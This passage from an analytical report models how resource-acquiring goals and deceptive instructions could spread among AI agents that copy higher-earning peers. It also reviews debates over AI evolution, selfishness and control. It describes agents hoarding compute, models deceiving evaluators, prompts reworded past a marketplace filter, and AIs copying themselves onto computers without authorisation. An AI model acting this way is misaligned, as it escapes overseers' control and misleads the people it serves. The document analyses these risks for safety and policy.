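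Adoption mattered less in southeastern Africa, where Bantu-speaking peoples brought farming. *Assessing the importance of cultural diffusion in the Bantu spread* attributes 33 to 47 percent of the speed of the southward spread to adoption, but at most 4 percent of the speed of the eastward spread. Copying therefore contributed almost nothing to the eastward spread, even though human reproduction is slow.

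This is consistent with the usual claim, made by Boyd, Richerson and Henrich in *The cultural evolution of technology*, that cultural evolution creates well-adapted tools much faster than genetic evolution adapts bodies. That claim is about how quickly improvements accumulate. How quickly an existing practice spreads to new users also depends on whether they meet someone who has it and whether they want to adopt it.

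### When copiers leave the goal behind

The times above assume that the goal always comes with the strategy. The next model, also this report's own calculation, drops that assumption. At the start, a share G of agents has both a profitable strategy and a resource-acquiring goal, and the others have neither. Only agents without the strategy copy, and they copy only agents that have it. The goal adds nothing to payoffs, so an agent with the strategy attracts the same number of copiers whether or not it has the goal. The model does not yet include replication.

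Let x be the share of agents with the strategy and g the share with the goal. When x grows by a small amount dx, a fraction g/x of the new users have copied a goal-holder, and a fraction h of those have taken the goal too. So

dg = h × (g/x) × dx, which is the same as dg/g = h × dx/x.

Every small percentage rise in x thus produces h times that percentage rise in g. Both shares start at G, so adding up the steps gives g = G × (x/G)^h. When everyone has the strategy, x is 1 and

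g = G^(1 − h).

For example, let 100 of 10,000 agents start with the strategy and the goal, and let h be 0.5. By the time 200 agents use the strategy, about 141 have the goal. When 1,000 use it, about 316 do, and when all 10,000 use it, 1,000 do. The goal falls behind because later copiers increasingly learn from agents that took the strategy without it. The final share of agents with the goal is:

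| Transfer share h | Starting from 0.1% | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At first, goal-holders earn $80 while everyone else earns $40. Each agent that copies the strategy without the goal also earns $80, so the goal-holders' lead over the average shrinks and disappears once every agent uses the strategy. The same thing happens in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, where the lineage that was well adapted from the start loses its growth advantage as the others learn.

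The speed of copying does not appear in the result. If agents compared themselves with peers every hour instead of every day, the population would reach the same final share sooner. Replication does change it, because a new copy of an agent keeps the original's goal. Including replication replaces h in the formula with (s + hc)/(s + c), an average in which replication counts as a transfer share of 1. With s = 0.05, c = 0.197 and 1 percent of agents starting with both strategy and goal, the shares become:

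| How the strategy spreads | Strategy, day 37 | Goal, day 37 | Strategy, day 184 | Goal, day 184 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication only | 6% | 6% | 99% | 99% |
| With copying, h = 1 | 99% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| With copying, h = 0.9 | 99% | 69% | over 99% | 69% |
| With copying, h = 0.5 | 99% | 16% | over 99% | 16% |
| With copying, h = 0 | 99% | 3% | over 99% | 3% |

Copying always helps the strategy spread, but it can help or hinder the spread of the goal. When half of all copiers also adopt the goal, it is more common with copying than without for about the first 59 days. After that, the goal would be more common under replication alone, because only agents with the goal would still have the profitable strategy. An operator worried about a resource-acquiring goal might therefore do better to publish the methods of the agents that have it than to keep them secret, provided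 the published version leaves out the goal.

Simulations of early farming show a similar contrast. Carrignon, Crema and colleagues (2024), in *Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking*, started with eight communities of foragers and two of farmers on a grid. The farmers also had habits with no practical effect, like a style of decorating pots. When farming raised birth rates and communities could neither adopt it nor exchange habits, the farmers' descendants spread with all their habits intact. When foragers could easily adopt farming, most communities took up at least part of it, but far fewer of the people who farmed had the original farmers' other habits. The association between farming and these habits grew stronger with larger families and weaker as farming became easier to adopt.

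The simulation only roughly matches the partial-transfer model. Each community adopted farming as a whole, and its members learned their other habits separately, so the researchers never varied a transfer share. Marriage between communities could also break the association, even when nobody adopted farming, because newcomers brought their own habits. The association survived when newcomers replaced those habits with local ones learned from older residents.

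Ackland, Signitzer and colleagues argued earlier, in *Cultural hitchhiking on the wave of advance of beneficial technologies*, that when a useful technology spreads, any trait already present alongside it, such as a language, could spread too. As Carrignon and colleagues describe that work, the farmers' advance can stall where the landscape changes, and their neighbours then adopt the technology without the other traits, which leaves a permanent cultural boundary. A similar boundary could form in a marketplace between two groups of agents if the second group can read the first group's skill files but not its system prompts.

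### What stops the process, and what restarts it

Once every agent has the profitable strategy, agents with the goal no longer earn more than the others, so they are no more likely to be copied. If pursuing the goal costs money, selection then works against it, because an agent that rents idle computers earns less than one that uses the same strategy without renting them.

In *Cultural linkage*, Yeh, Fogarty and Kandler (2019) simulated 1,000 individuals who preferred to copy peers with high payoffs and also took over any traits linked to the one they were copying. A single innovator had the most profitable version of one trait and a rare version of another. When links were common, the rare version often spread to a majority even if it was useless. Harmful versions reached a majority less often, and they disappeared sooner once most individuals had the most profitable version of the first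 trait. Links made a harmful version more common at its peak, but then helped a better version replace it.

A new strategy can start the goal spreading again if goal-holders are the first to use it. Suppose that, in the example that ended with the goal at 10 percent, a still better strategy is adopted first by a random group of goal-holders who make up 1 percent of all agents. With h = 0.5, the goal rises to 18 percent by the time everyone has switched. After eight such rounds, counting the one that ended at 10 percent, more than half of all agents have the goal. But if the inventors of the second strategy don't have the goal, its share falls to about 9 percent, because some goal-holders lose it when they copy. If goal-holders invent new strategies only in proportion to their share of the population, these gains and losses cancel out on average.

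Goal-holders could well invent more than their share, because spare computing power lets them run more experiments. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* suggests that this advantage has diminishing returns. In its example, trying ten variants per generation instead of one shortens adaptation from 6.2 generations to 3.9. On problems where even a lucky attempt closes only part of the gap, extra variants help only up to a limit, however much computing power an agent has.

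Copying alone does not bring back lost variety, such as the lineages that disappeared in the skill-file experiment. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, random changes kept the population fluctuating around a typical mix of set-ups instead of settling on one.

A uniform population also has shared weaknesses. Lo and Zhao model lineages whose agents fail together because they run on the same weights and infrastructure. In one of their examples, humans restore only the agents that were helping them when the failure occurred, so the type that devotes everything to its own replication dies out at the first failure. If every agent had copied that type beforehand, the whole population would die out.

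When no spare machines remain, agents can replicate only by displacing others, but they can still copy successful strategies. Scarcity may, however, slow the spread of hoarding, because the rent for computing power rises as more agents compete for it, making hoarding more expensive.

Hiding payoffs slows selection. Agents that can't see what their peers earn may have a net copying rate close to zero, but a rich agent can still pay for copies of itself even if no one knows its balance. In the translators' case, this would lengthen the takeover from 37 days back to 184. The strategy would then spread only through these paid copies, which always have the original agent's goal as well.

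Conditions can change before copying or selection has finished reshaping the population. If customers stop caring about quick replies, the $80 prompt no longer earns the most and copiers switch to whichever prompt does, but agents may keep a goal they picked up earlier. When selection is slow, a population is likely to still be adjusting when conditions change again. Lo and Zhao simulated AI populations after humans had stopped penalising unhelpful systems, with selection among lineages but no copying between them. The average behaviour took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to its long-run level, depending on the case.

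### A theory of AIs that design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, analyzes replication when AI systems design their own successors. Genetic mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents all possible programs as an infinite tree, whose branches never rejoin or lead back to an earlier program. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing particular successors. Humans control only each program's fitness, the amount of computing resources they give to its descendants.

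Fitness does not always rise in this model. If each program can design only one successor, and that successor is always less fit, fitness can fall to zero because selection has no alternatives. A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its descendants multiply per generation. A very fit program can still have a low lineage exponent if it designs poor successors, and other lineages will then eventually crowd out its descendants.

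Harris proves that average fitness converges to the highest reachable level under two assumptions. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which Harris calls η-locking, is that every program has at least some fixed probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only makes more locked copies.

The proof takes any growth rate slightly below the maximum. However close that rate is to the maximum, the locked lines that grow faster than it take over, because all the other programs together grow no faster than it. The fittest of those other programs lose a fraction η of their descendants to the locked lines, which slows their growth.

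If we assume only that each program has probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, long-run growth has a lower bound, but average fitness can keep rising and falling. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with zero fitness can remain a large part of the population even with locking, because a new design can be so fit that it outgrows all earlier locked copies while most of its own successors have zero fitness.

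Harris applies the main result to deception. In this application, an AI's fitness is the sum of its gains from real capability and its gains from misleading human evaluators, and successors inherit the two independently. With an upper limit and η-locking, both gains converge to their highest reachable levels, because their sum can't reach its maximum unless each of them does. The same reasoning would apply to a resource-acquiring goal that itself added to fitness, but not to one that merely accompanied a profitable strategy, as in the partial-transfer model.

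The assumption of independence matters here. If deceptive AIs designed less capable successors, for instance, the fittest reachable combination might contain little deception. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment. This could remove the reward for deceiving people, but AIs might still exploit the tests.

High fitness also doesn't guarantee that AIs are useful. Harris shows that if usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, its expected value settles at its level at maximum fitness. But if a single bad program can do unlimited damage, the expected outcome can remain catastrophic even when almost every program is close to maximum fitness.

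The theorem predicts where a population ends up but not how long it takes to get there. If a deceptive line earned 10 percent more resources than an equally capable honest line by misleading evaluators, and both made only exact copies of themselves, the deceptive line would need about 96 generations to grow from 1 to 99 percent of the population. Copying between agents could shorten this, since honest agents could adopt the deceptive method before the deceptive line outgrew them. It could also work against deception, by letting honest agents copy a deceptive rival's capable design without the lies. Harris's model allows neither, because its AIs don't communicate and can't reuse parts of one another's code.

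## Who does the selecting: humans, markets or the agents

In Harris's model, humans decide how much computing power goes to each AI's descendants. Nobody has that much control over the translators' marketplace. The human owner of a translator that earns $40 may install the prompt of one that earns $80. So many customers may leave a translator that it can't pay for its servers. Or a translator with permission to edit its own system prompt may read a higher-earning peer's prompt and copy whatever looks useful.

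Owners select for what they measure, which is usually income. An owner can read a prompt before installing it, delete a sentence from it, such as one about renting computers, or switch the agent off. But owners control only their own agents, and an owner who deletes a profitable sentence earns less than a competitor who keeps it.

Markets remove agents that spend more than they earn, so they favour whatever the rules make profitable. In Pilgrim and colleagues' two markets, the same model became careful where mistakes were fined and careless where tokens were charged for. No single customer chooses such a result or can prevent it. The company that runs the marketplace can prevent it by changing its fees, fines or refunds, and a regulator could require the company to do so.

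Agents that choose for themselves which strategies to copy favour visible ones that fit their training and instructions. An operator can stop them from making this choice alone by locking the prompt file or requiring operator approval for each change. If an agent rents its own server and pays the bill, the hosting company may be the only party able to switch it off.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. Its abstract distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

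One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, without anyone scoring them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that such simulations have produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races between them, all inside sealed-off computers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a harder case. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think it is getting closer to an ecosystem, because the agents also get better at rewriting code, including their own. Boudry replies that humans chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have successors.

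An owner who inspects prompts and chooses one to install acts like a breeder. Agents that edit themselves in an open market without supervision would resemble a natural ecosystem. A market in which owners copy whatever earns the most is hard to classify as either, because humans make every decision but don't need to examine the dispositions they are spreading.

### Selfish agents that nobody asked for

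Dan Hendrycks made the earlier case for worry in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). In his 2024 lecture slides, he summarises the argument that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies.

Hendrycks defines selfishness by an agent's behavior rather than its intentions. The slides describe self-preservation, deception and power-seeking as useful for spreading information. In this sense, a prompt that makes its agent hoard computers is selfish if the hoarding gets the prompt copied.

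The argument doesn't require companies to prefer selfish agents. In a passage that *The Selfish Machine* quotes, Hendrycks expects corporations and governments to adopt the most effective agents they can get, and to hand over more and more decisions to them, because those that refuse will fall behind their rivals. Hendrycks expects these agents to be deceptive and power-seeking.

Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's three conditions (variation, heredity and selection) hold for dog breeding as well as for wild animals, so knowing that a population meets them isn't enough to predict which traits will spread. Gathering resources helps almost any wild animal to leave offspring, but when humans decide which animals breed, it helps only if humans like it. People killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds became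 meek and obedient. Which traits spread therefore depends on who controls reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich argue that humans still control it for AI systems, because they decide which ones to develop, approve and release.

Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can have results that no competitor intended, but point out that it need not make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Travellers cared about safety, investigators examined every accident, and an airline with a bad record could lose its customers or go bankrupt. They admit that AI has many more uses and ways to fail than aircraft do, but they don't think this would favour selfishness in particular.

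The airline example depends on customers learning about failures. A plane crash makes the news, and the airline loses business. A leaderboard that shows only income leaves out harm to others, such as when one translator's hoarding raises its rivals' computing bills. Owners who copy from that leaderboard can't select for safety, even if they want to.

Boudry and Friederich also do not equate domestication with safety. Humans can control reproduction throughout and still select for dangerous traits, as some people did when they bred dogs to fight. An army could likewise breed AI systems for their ability to kill.

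### Owners who breed for income

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims for a planned result, from unconscious selection, in which people favour some of their animals and the breed changes as a side effect. *The Selfish Machine* mentions unconscious selection as Darwin's stepping stone from breeding to nature. Copying the highest earner fits the description of unconscious selection well.

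Suppose one version of the $80 prompt also tells the translator to rent computers and sublet them, which brings in another $5 a day. Owners who compare incomes will install the $85 version to earn the extra $5. Together they fill the marketplace with agents that accumulate computers, although none of them wanted such an agent. If they had compared customer ratings instead, the two versions would have tied.

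Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, quoted by Boudry, object that the comparison with breeding assumes centralised control. When developers release models and agent templates openly, anyone can copy and change them cheaply, and users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting. The three consider this closer to ecology than to breeding.

Boudry answers that domestication usually had no central direction either. Medieval crops and dogs came from countless separate decisions, many of them unconscious. Breeders who want different traits also pull a species in different directions, as the variety of dogs shows, so many selectors make it less likely that all AI systems will become one selfish type.

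This reply works as long as the selectors want different things. Dog breeders did, since some wanted dogs for herding, some for hunting and some as lapdogs. Owners who copy the agents that earn the most all apply the same criterion, even if they have never met. Some variety would survive because customers differ. Law firms might pay for accuracy, for example, and restaurants for speed. But an agent that has computers to sublet can earn money from them whichever customers it serves. Payoff-biased copying could therefore lead owners to converge on agents that acquire resources.

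Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that selection continues after a developer has finished a model. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for engagement, posts that spread widely or the ability to get past filters. Boudry accepts this but sees it as breeding by people with bad aims, comparable to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. In his view, calling the resulting AI selfish would be as misleading as saying that poodles manipulate their owners with fluffy fur.

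For the translators, both descriptions predict that agents accumulate computers, but they differ in whom one would have to persuade. If owners' wish for income drives the process, a charge on idle computers or liability for damage caused by hoarding would give owners a reason to choose differently. Among ownerless agents that copy each other, a charge would work only by making hoarders poorer or less attractive to copy.

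Humans who select agents also have to identify the helpful ones. In the model by Lo and Zhao, natural selection can favour a mixture of behaviour that helps humans and behaviour that serves the AI itself. But if humans' accuracy in directing support to helpful AI systems falls below a threshold, selection favours no alignment at all. When owners and customers use income to decide which agents to support, their accuracy depends on how closely income follows usefulness.

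### What breeders can see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think developers will make AI harder to control by selecting it for intelligence, whereas selecting sheep for wool has not had this effect. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains their view that smarter systems will be more able and more likely to deceive people and escape control. Selecting for intelligence would therefore slowly weaken developers' control over the systems' other traits.

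Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. After decades of selection for skill, they play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control than before, which shows that skill doesn't automatically bring a drive to dominate. The example is less reassuring about agents that work with money and servers, because a chess program has nothing to acquire and nobody selects it for acquiring things. Owners who copy the agents that earn the most may be selecting for acquisition directly.

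The two sides continued the argument in July 2026, in the journal that had published *Evolvable AI*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make the narrower point that as AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry agrees in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

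The history of breeding partly supports both sides. *The Selfish Machine* itself mentions that farmers who knew nothing about genetics sometimes bred poisonous potatoes. They could discard a bad variety once somebody had fallen ill. The same approach works for AI as long as the failures are small and visible enough to learn from.

Better tests help, but perhaps not enough alone. In simulations by Eicher (2026), evaluators selected among models by testing them. Even when a model's test results correlated with its true value at 0.8, the amount of deception that became permanent varied from run to run. Deception fell significantly, without a loss of alignment, only when the evaluators improved, the tests adapted and the models could mutate. An owner who looks only at income doesn't meet these conditions, because income is a single fixed test.

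### Whether deception needs a deceiver

The dispute over deception is the most relevant to copying. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive behaviour gives an AI leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training. The AI could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with variations, which would make an ecosystem possible.

Boudry thinks that current models produce only the appearance of deception. They continue stories as they learned to from human writing, so a model in a story about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver's survival or reproduction. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't know that it is deceiving birds, but the genes for the pattern spread because it fools them. Boudry sees nothing comparable in a deployed language model, since its future spread doesn't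 depend on whom it fools. Developers who notice deception also train it out of the next version.

That may be right about a chatbot whose developer alone decides what comes next, but payoff-biased copying supplies the feedback that Boudry finds missing. If a translator's prompt tells it to promise delivery in an hour whatever the job, and the promise wins customers, the prompt earns more and attracts more copiers. The instruction then spreads because the promise misleads people, much as the moth's pattern spreads because it misleads birds, even if neither the agent nor the prompt's writer planned it.

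According to Boudry, Darwinian selection for deception would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness both inherited and advantageous in the environment where selection takes place. The bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues partly met this standard, since false claims and win rates rose together, but it had no competition between lineages.

*The Selfish Machine* also discusses agents that hide selfish aims to survive selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that such agents must already be selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. Copying by income avoids this circularity, because a profitable instruction can spread without being hidden if owners never look for it.

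### Imperfect control and borrowed parts

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect any imperfect attempt to control how AI reproduces to select for AI that evades control, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that centralised human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

A filter on copied prompts could have this effect. Suppose the marketplace blocks every prompt that mentions renting computers. A prompt to "secure spare capacity" still gets through. If copiers reword prompts, as in the arithmetic market, more such versions will appear, and soon the only hoarding prompts left will be ones the filter misses. The filter may still be worth having, since it removes the earliest hoarding prompts and slows the spread of the rest, but its success rate on old prompts would overstate how well it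 works on new ones.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and others in which models broke into computers and made unauthorised copies there. They say this copying makes an ecosystem possible but is not yet a result of evolution.

Boudry thinks AI systems will probably reproduce on their own in the wild at some point, by accident or through malice, and agrees that they would be hard to eradicate. Boudry thinks the most likely result is a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI systems hunt down the others. Computer viruses have not so far caused a true catastrophe. But most of them spread without mutating, as *The Selfish Machine* notes when it lists them among the marginal cases of natural selection, so they are only a rough guide to agents that rewrite themselves.

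The two sides disagree more about when to act than about what to do. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should act to prevent the worst of them without waiting for certainty. Boudry objects that governments following this principle weigh the dangers of a technology but ignore the harm of going without it. Boudry's example is the people who died from air pollution because of opposition to nuclear power. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

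Such a ban would not stop existing agents from borrowing from each other. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by picking up a gene from a quite different lineage, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), *Evolvable AI* warns that AI could do the same on purpose. A language model might identify an ability it lacks, find the code for it and build it in.

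A translator could assemble a worrying ability this way out of harmless parts. It might copy one peer's routine for saving money, a second's script for renting servers, and a third's instructions for launching new instances. It could then sustain copies of itself, which none of the three peers could do. An owner who checked only whether each part came from a reputable agent would find nothing wrong.

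Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same kind of borrowing. They argue that natural selection weakens when developers share improvements freely, because the lines of descent become tangled. This is convincing for whole agents, since if every translator contains pieces from fifty others, no agent has a lineage that could win. But selection can still act on the pieces. A sentence that raises income can spread through a thousand otherwise unrelated prompts, as a resistance gene spreads between species of bacteria.

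Borrowing in pieces also lowers the transfer share for goals that earn nothing. It protects least against instructions that are both acquisitive and profitable, like the one about subletting computers.

### Selection for being useful

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a deeper reason to doubt that AI will become selfish. A living thing has to keep taking in food and energy to rebuild itself, or it dies. Natural selection has therefore given organisms internal drives to obtain resources and defend them from rivals. An AI system doesn't maintain itself. If the electricity fails, it stops, and the data centre's staff deal with the problem.

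AI also gets its goals from its users' requests. Technologies survive by being useful to people, so Heylighen expects selection to make AI submissive, even sycophantic, which is nearly the opposite of selfish. The danger then is that AI will tell disturbed or deluded people what they want to hear. Heylighen cites cases in which chatbots did this and some of the users killed themselves.

This argument is strongest for an AI whose owner pays the bills. It is weaker for a translator that pays for its own hosting and disappears when its money runs out. Such a translator still has no body to maintain and perhaps no feelings, but instructions that protect its bank balance help it survive. The arithmetic market worked this way, and the prompts that kept agents solvent multiplied.

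Heylighen also discusses Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. Schools that aim for high test scores, for example, start teaching to the test. Income measures usefulness fairly well while customers can judge what they are buying, but many people who order a translation can't read the language it is in. They may pay more for a translator that sounds confident and praises the original text than for an accurate one.

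Owners who copied such a translator would spread flattery, as Heylighen predicts, while those who copied the one that sublets computers would spread acquisitive behavior. Both groups would be selecting by income. The dispute over whether AI is becoming selfish or servile may therefore have different answers in different markets, and both traits may spread in the same market.

Boudry adds that an animal's goals are lasting drives that it carries from one situation to the next, while an AI system's programmed goals are narrow targets that depend on context. By this standard, a translator that rents computers only because of an instruction in its prompt has no drive for resources, and would stop if somebody deleted the instruction. That helps an owner who reads the prompt. But copying doesn't require a drive, and a thousand agents following the same instruction would use as many computers as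 they would if they had a drive for resources.

### Channels for copying in 2026

Payoff-biased copying requires a copier that can see what others earn and has access to something it can copy. Whether the result looks more like breeding or like an ecosystem depends on who then chooses what to copy.

Skills on GitHub meet the second condition, since anyone, including an agent with web access, can read and copy the files in a public repository. But GitHub ranks projects by stars, the number of accounts that have bookmarked them, and not by what their users earn. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration* reports that OpenClaw, software for running agents that remember past sessions and act without waiting for a message, gained its first 100,000 stars within weeks of its launch in late 2025 and reached 240,000 by early 2026. The paper interprets this growth as a sign of developer interest,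 so the choice lay mostly with humans. Copying a project because many others have starred it is closer to conformist or prestige-biased copying than to payoff bias.

In SkillClaw, a central program improves the skills that agents share. It can change every connected agent at once without any of them comparing earnings. Whoever sets the criteria for an improvement therefore acts as a breeder for all the connected agents, and could remove a bad instruction everywhere as quickly as the program spread it.

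On the public wiki that De Marzo and colleagues studied, the agents themselves decided what to copy. Of the three cases, this is the closest to an ecosystem but the least like payoff bias, because newcomers chose what to copy by how visible it was, not how successful, and they copied habits rather than whole setups.

A marketplace where agents sell their services could combine the missing conditions. If it published each agent's income but kept the prompts private, competitors would know whom to copy but would have to infer how. If it published prompts but showed only ratings, they would copy what pleased customers. Publishing both income and prompts would recreate the translators' situation, and if agents could also edit themselves, their owners would no longer be involved. The company that runs the marketplace makes these choices when it designs the site.

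Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to recognise such situations. They would assess a system of agents for five properties:

- agents can replicate or create new instances on their own;
- prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later agents;
- something introduces variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning;
- rewards, engagement, market performance or another pressure selects among the variants;
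- the agents can act on their surroundings, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

Developers of high-impact systems would also have to keep lineage records for prompts, memories and tools, and could not let agents acquire cloud resources or deploy themselves without supervision.

Requiring the first property could mislead an assessor. A fixed population of translators that copy each other's prompts creates no new instances, yet a hoarding prompt can take over the population. A rule that put AI reproduction under central control would also miss this case if it covered only the launch of new agents. Lineage records would partly fix this because they show which prompt came from which. To show whether agents had copied high earners, the records would also have to include the earnings each copier could see at the time.
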